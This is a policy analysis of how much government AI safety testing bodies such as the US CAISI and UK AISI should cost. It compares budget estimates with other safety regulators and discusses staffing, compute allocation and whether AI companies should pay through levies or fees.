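IFP's estimate of $84 million a year for CAISI includes a cost for each of the centre's official tasks. The staff numbers in the table are those costs divided by IFP's figure of $350,000 per technical employee, of which $195,200 is salary.

| Task | $ million | Technical staff, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 | 70 |
| Running tests and following AI progress | 13.7 | 39 |
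| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | 10.2 | 29 |
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 | 10 |
| **Total** | **52.0** | **148** |

Leaders, support staff and overheads bring this to about $71 million, and outside contracts and computing account for the rest. IFP also priced a smaller version at $26 million. That version could run basic tests for the most serious risks, but do little to protect companies' AI secrets or add AI to industry standards for responding to security incidents. The administration's request of $27 million would fund roughly this version.

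Some of IFP's assumptions look optimistic. It expects many tests to last for years without major updates, but AI's cyber skills are improving so fast that a test that is hard today could be useless within a year or two. Computing may also cost more than the 8% of staff and overhead costs that IFP assumes. At 50%, the total would be about $114 million.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes an enlarged CAISI with 80 to 150 technical staff and a secure computing centre with 128 to 512 advanced chips. At $30,000 each, 512 chips would cost about $15 million, compared with a total setup cost of $155 million to $275 million. Security accounts for much of the plan's cost, because some tests require a full copy of the model, which the government must then protect from foreign spies.

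The table converts AISI's budget at the market rate of about 75 pence to the dollar.

| Budget or estimate | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 allocation | 10 |
| CAISI in Obernolte's bill | 20 |
| CAISI, IFP's smaller version | 26 |
| CAISI, administration's request for 2027 | 27 |
| CAISI, Federation of American Scientists | 67–155 |
| AISI before October 2026 | 80 |
| CAISI, IFP's full version | 84 |
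| CAISI, Obernolte's own estimate | about 100 |
| AISI with the October money, averaged over four years | 120 |

Obernolte had withdrawn an amendment for $100 million, but he told Kratsios that CAISI would need "closer to $100 million a year", FedScoop reported. The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because IFP checked its staffing against AISI's and the Federation of American Scientists lists AISI's first £100 million as a comparison. If Britain chose the wrong size for AISI, the American estimates may be wrong in the same direction.

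HM Treasury listed what AISI's extra £120 million is for, including testing new systems and developing technical standards, but not what each task would cost. This makes it hard to judge whether the money is enough.

Estimating the cost of tasks also can't show whether they are the right ones. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million, CAISI could do much the same work as now, but slightly better. With $84 million, it could do a lot more testing, but companies could still ignore the results.

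### Aviation, nuclear power and medicines

The US spends far more on checking the safety of other technologies. These are approximate figures for fiscal 2024.

| Regulator | Yearly budget | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration, safety office | $1.7 billion | Mostly taxes on airline tickets and fuel |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | $0.9 billion | Mostly fees from the nuclear industry |
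| Food and Drug Administration, human medicines | over $2 billion | About two-thirds fees from drug companies |

These regulators also do much more than CAISI. The aviation office employs thousands of people and certifies pilots, mechanics and airlines as well as aircraft. CAISI has a few dozen staff and cannot license anything, so its budget should be smaller.

Spending per item is a fairer comparison. The nuclear regulator's budget is about $10 million for each of the country's roughly 95 power reactors, as much as Congress gives CAISI to cover every advanced AI model. The true figure per reactor is lower, because part of the budget pays for overseeing medical materials and waste. Still, the comparison suggests that $84 million would not be extravagant for AI, especially if the worst accidents could be as bad as many researchers fear.

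The comparison is limited because safety budgets often grow after disasters, so they reflect past accidents as much as a judgement about what is worth spending in advance. Congress created the aviation agency in 1958, two years after a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people.

Drug companies also pay for their own clinical trials, while the regulator mainly reviews the evidence. Bengio and colleagues would similarly require AI developers to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Companies already make safety cases for aircraft and medical devices. Requiring them for AI would move much of the cost of testing to developers, but the government would still need experts who could spot a bad argument.

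### Are there enough researchers?

Money is of little use if a safety body can't find people to hire. At IFP's cost per employee, $310 billion would pay for nearly 900,000 technical staff, but the world probably has only a few thousand AI safety researchers. Spending on that scale would mostly raise salaries or fund other work relabelled as AI safety.

The objection is much weaker against an $84 million budget, which needs about 150 technical people. AISI has already hired more than 100. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has brought top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. The US may find recruiting such people harder because of its salary limits and because the White House removed one CAISI director after four days.

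The speed of a budget increase is a bigger problem than its size. If AISI spent all of its extra £30 million a year on technical staff at £200,000 each, it would hire 150 people, more than doubling its technical team. New managers would have to train newer recruits, and the quality of testing might drop for a while. The Federation of American Scientists' plan allows for this by starting with computing borrowed from the Energy Department, adding new hiring powers after six months, and reaching full capacity only after 18 months.

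Governments can also fund safety without hiring anyone. Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, like the one Britain has made for AI chips. If nobody succeeds, the government pays little or nothing. A prize works best for a clear goal, such as a reliable way to find hidden backdoors in a model, and less well for everyday testing, which needs a permanent team.

### Safety research that speeds up AI

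Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as a way to make AI follow human wishes, and later helped turn language models into popular products. A government that funds such work may speed up the development of dangerous models while counting the money as safety spending.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a related problem, how an AI company divides its computing power. The company starts by giving 50% to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. In one scenario, the probability of catastrophe is then 75%. Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts it to 51%. Early work helps more because it makes every later model safer. These probabilities come from Gan's assumptions about risk, so they are illustrations of the mechanism, not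 forecasts.

Gan also finds that fixing the safety share in advance does little harm, unless safety research speeds up capability too. In that case, the harm from the same share can vary considerably, and it is better to learn more before choosing one. This is a reason to be careful about fixing a share such as one-third.

Safety research can make AI models more capable, but that isn't a good reason to keep CAISI small. Testing whether a model can help make a weapon does little to improve the model, and securing the computers that store it does little too. Companies also have good reasons to pay for safety research that improves their products, so public money is better spent on work they have less reason to do, such as independent tests that might delay a release.

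### Should companies pay?

AI companies create the risks and earn the profits, so it seems fair for them to pay for the testing. They can also afford it. A levy of about 3 cents on every $100 that investors put into American AI companies in 2025 would raise $84 million.

Relying on companies to fund safety research voluntarily is less promising. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI, but it disbanded the team in charge less than a year later. Jones told Gilson that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each may prefer that everyone slows down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. A tax on all of them avoids this problem, and Jones suggests taxing GPUs to fund safety research.

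Fees like those for drug approval could also fund AI safety bodies. In 2025, a company applying for approval of a new drug generally paid the US regulator about $4.3 million. If AI companies paid the same for each major model, 20 models a year would raise $86 million, enough for IFP's full version of CAISI. The US nuclear regulator charges just over $300 an hour for much of its work, so companies with complicated projects pay more. An hourly charge would suit AI models that need weeks of testing, but it could tempt companies to argue for shorter tests.

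Congress introduced the drug fees in 1992, after companies had complained for years about slow reviews. The regulator hired more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. Critics worry that the fees have made the regulator too eager to please the industry. The danger would be greater in AI, where a few companies build most of the leading models and a safety body could lose much of its income if one of them stopped paying. A compulsory fee paid to the treasury, with Congress setting CAISI's budget separately, would reduce this danger.

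IFP suggests a voluntary version, a charity linked to NIST that could accept money from companies and philanthropists. It would pay for extras such as fellowships, while Congress would still fund CAISI's core work. This limit is sensible because companies could threaten to stop donating to the body that examines them.

If companies have to pay for safety research, the effect on customers depends on what the companies cut. In Gan's model, safety research can take computing power from customers or from capability research, and the better choice depends partly on how the company uses its computers now. According to its 2026 accounts, one leading company spent at least 73% of its computing budget on things other than serving paying customers. At that level, Gan finds that customers lose less if the computing power comes from capability research, even though better models then arrive later.
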